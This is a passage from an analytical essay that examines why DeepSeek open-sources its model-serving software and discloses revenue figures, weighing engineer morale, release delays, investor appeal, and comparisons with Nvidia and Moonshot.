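The explanation is weaker for DeepInfer because few developers have the chips it requires, and fixes for the one model it supports are of little interest to people who use other models. In April 2025 DeepSeek considered a public engine too much work to maintain. Releasing the production engine makes it easier to bring outside fixes into the live service, but nobody outside the company can tell how many it uses.

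### Attracting and keeping engineers

Liang told investors that the only interest DeepSeek couldn't compromise on was keeping its team together. He believed that if the important people stayed, DeepSeek would eventually build AGI, and money and other resources would follow. So even a small effect on recruitment or morale could matter more to him than some lost API revenue.

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, has linked openness to morale for years. In 2024 he said that engineers feel great accomplishment when others follow their innovations. Fidelity's *DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng puts focus on Chinese innovation* quotes him as saying that a company with an open-source culture gains soft power, and that the world's hardest problems attract the best people. In 2026 he described openness as a concession that makes employees proud and holds the company together. He said people cheered in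 the company's group chat when DeepSeek cut the price of one model to a quarter of its previous level.

When Liang spoke of a "sweet point" at the meeting, he seems to have meant that DeepSeek is the right size to run its models cheaply, which makes openness less risky. In the longer transcript, he uses the phrase after explaining that few companies can match DeepSeek's costs, because very small ones lack the people to optimise a large service and very large ones find it difficult to organise the work. The popular quotation in elsewhere's *梁文锋四小时投资人会议上都说了什么？* (2026) is misleading because it presents open source as the "sweet point" for a company of DeepSeek's size.

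A company that publishes to please its engineers would show off difficult, original work, even when few outsiders could use it, and would explain the ideas in detail. This motive would help explain why DeepSeek described its whole service in March 2025 without publishing the engine, and why it explained in 2026 how its cache manager works without releasing the code. The adoption and upkeep explanations don't account for this well. Engineers can earn their peers' respect with a good description alone, and the code that connects the parts of a cluster takes a lot of work to clean up and impresses hardly anyone.

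It is hard to tell how well this works. Liang said that fewer people leave DeepSeek than leave its competitors, but the transcript gives no figures. He also said that stock options from the first funding round had greatly reduced the risk of losing people, so money matters too. Publishing can even help competitors recruit DeepSeek's staff, because papers and code show who did the work.

### Losing little by publishing

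Liang has given two reasons why DeepSeek loses little by publishing. In 2024 he emphasised that competitors would catch up anyway, and in 2026 he argued that most of them couldn't match DeepSeek's costs even if it told them everything. If competitors will catch up anyway, DeepSeek should keep a technique to itself for a while and publish it before the advantage disappears, but if most of them can't match its costs, it has no reason to wait.

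The dates fit the first better, at least for software that mainly reduces costs:

| Release | Delay | Main use for outsiders |
|---|---|---|
| Kernels for V3.2-Exp | None | Running the new attention method |
| Kernels for V4 in SGLang | None | Running the model on launch day |
| FlashMLA, DeepEP and DeepGEMM | About two months after V3 | Making the service cheaper |
| DSpark | About seven weeks after it entered live service | Making the service faster and cheaper |
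| DeepInfer | 41 days after V4.1-Flash | Making the service cheaper |
| Ascend versions of the main libraries | About five months after V4 first ran on Huawei chips | Using Huawei's chips efficiently |

Outsiders can usually run a new DeepSeek model as soon as it is released, but they wait weeks or months for the software that makes it cheap to run. Until then, DeepSeek can run the model for less than they can.

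DeepSeek hasn't said that it delays releases to keep this advantage. Its engineers may have needed the time to finish the code and separate it from internal systems. Much of that separation is done now that DeepInfer is public, so another six-week delay for the next model would be better evidence of a deliberate head start than the first was.

DeepSeek still needs a reason to publish, because publishing takes effort even if the company loses little by it. The small loss makes the other explanations more believable, since even a modest gain in reputation, outside help or morale would be enough to justify publishing.

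### Nvidia and Moonshot

Nvidia also gives away serving software, including the engine TensorRT-LLM and Dynamo, which coordinates engines across many machines. Its motive is clear because it sells chips. TensorRT-LLM runs only on Nvidia's hardware, so every company that adopts it has a reason to buy more. DeepSeek doesn't sell chips, although its releases for Huawei's chips may help secure its own future supply.

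Moonshot is a better comparison because it also publishes models and sells access to them. In 2024, the company and researchers at Tsinghua University described Mooncake, the platform behind its Kimi assistant, and published anonymised records of real requests. They then released code from the platform, including the cache store that vLLM and SGLang can use.

DeepSeek isn't the only model company to publish software from its live service. It has gone further than Moonshot by releasing an engine and disclosing how much its GPUs earn, but Moonshot has published the kind of cache software that DeepSeek withheld. Liang claimed that DeepSeek had intended to be open from the start, whereas Zhipu, another Chinese company with open models, seemed to have been pushed into it. Zhipu is a competitor, though, and outsiders can't verify either company's motives.

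Mooncake also shows that an AI company can make its cache software general enough for other engines. DeepSeek's explanation, that its own cache manager depends too heavily on internal systems, may still be true, since the manager has to work with 3FS and V4.1-Flash's two kinds of cache. The obstacle to publishing it would then be the work of rewriting it for other clusters, which could take months.

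A company that only wanted to help would probably make that effort, because good caching can save a host more money than a somewhat faster engine. That value is also a commercial reason to keep the code private, and Alibaba already sells a cache store. But DeepSeek described how its manager works, which a company determined to protect its methods wouldn't have done. The evidence fits a company that is willing to share ideas but puts limited effort into making them usable. It doesn't show whether DeepSeek also wanted to protect its income.

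### Why publish the figures?

When DeepSeek released DeepInfer, it disclosed that each GPU brought in $38 an hour, though it could have left the figure out. Competitors can use it to estimate how much they could earn, and customers can use it to estimate how far prices could fall. 董 argues that DeepSeek could have used its engineering lead to protect its profits for a while, but seems uninterested in doing so.

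DeepSeek may have had a commercial reason to publish the figure, which would appeal to investors. It completed its first outside funding round in June 2026, raising more than 50 billion yuan, about 20 billion of it from Liang himself. It began a second round in July at a valuation of about $71 billion and was preparing to list its shares in Shanghai in 2027 (林, 2026, *梁文锋与投资人4小时闭门会内容流出 AGI才是目标 不急着现在抢芝麻*). It suspended the second round after Liang's comments went viral (Stanciuc, 2026, *DeepSeek pauses fundraising after founder's leaked comments go viral*). An investor who had turned down the first round told 刘 that DeepSeek disclosed too little, for example about how it planned to make money. Three months later, the $38 figure showed that its service could bring in a lot of money per GPU. DeepSeek hasn't said that it published the figure for this reason.

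DeepSeek probably didn't publish the 545% figure in March 2025 to attract investors. High-Flyer, Liang's hedge fund, was funding the company at the time, and Liang had said in July 2024 that DeepSeek had no plans to raise funds in the short term. DeepSeek may have published the figure to show that its low prices weren't a temporary subsidy, which would give customers less reason to fear a sudden price rise. Liang had already said in 2024 that DeepSeek neither subsidised its prices nor made exorbitant profits. But DeepSeek could have made this point without explaining the design of its whole service. The engineers' wish for recognition better explains why the March article included so much of that detail.

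In the selected answers published in The Low Down's *Full transcript of DeepSeek founder Liang Wenfeng's fundraising meeting* (2026), Liang says that DeepSeek has to survive as a company and that the government won't give it "a single cent". If technical progress stopped, he says, DeepSeek would put all its effort into selling API access, which he thinks could support a listed company. It would then depend on the business that its free software helps competitors enter. 林 reports that DeepSeek has promised potential investors it will continue to publish its work, but it made that promise while API sales were still, in Liang's words, a by-product of the work on AGI.
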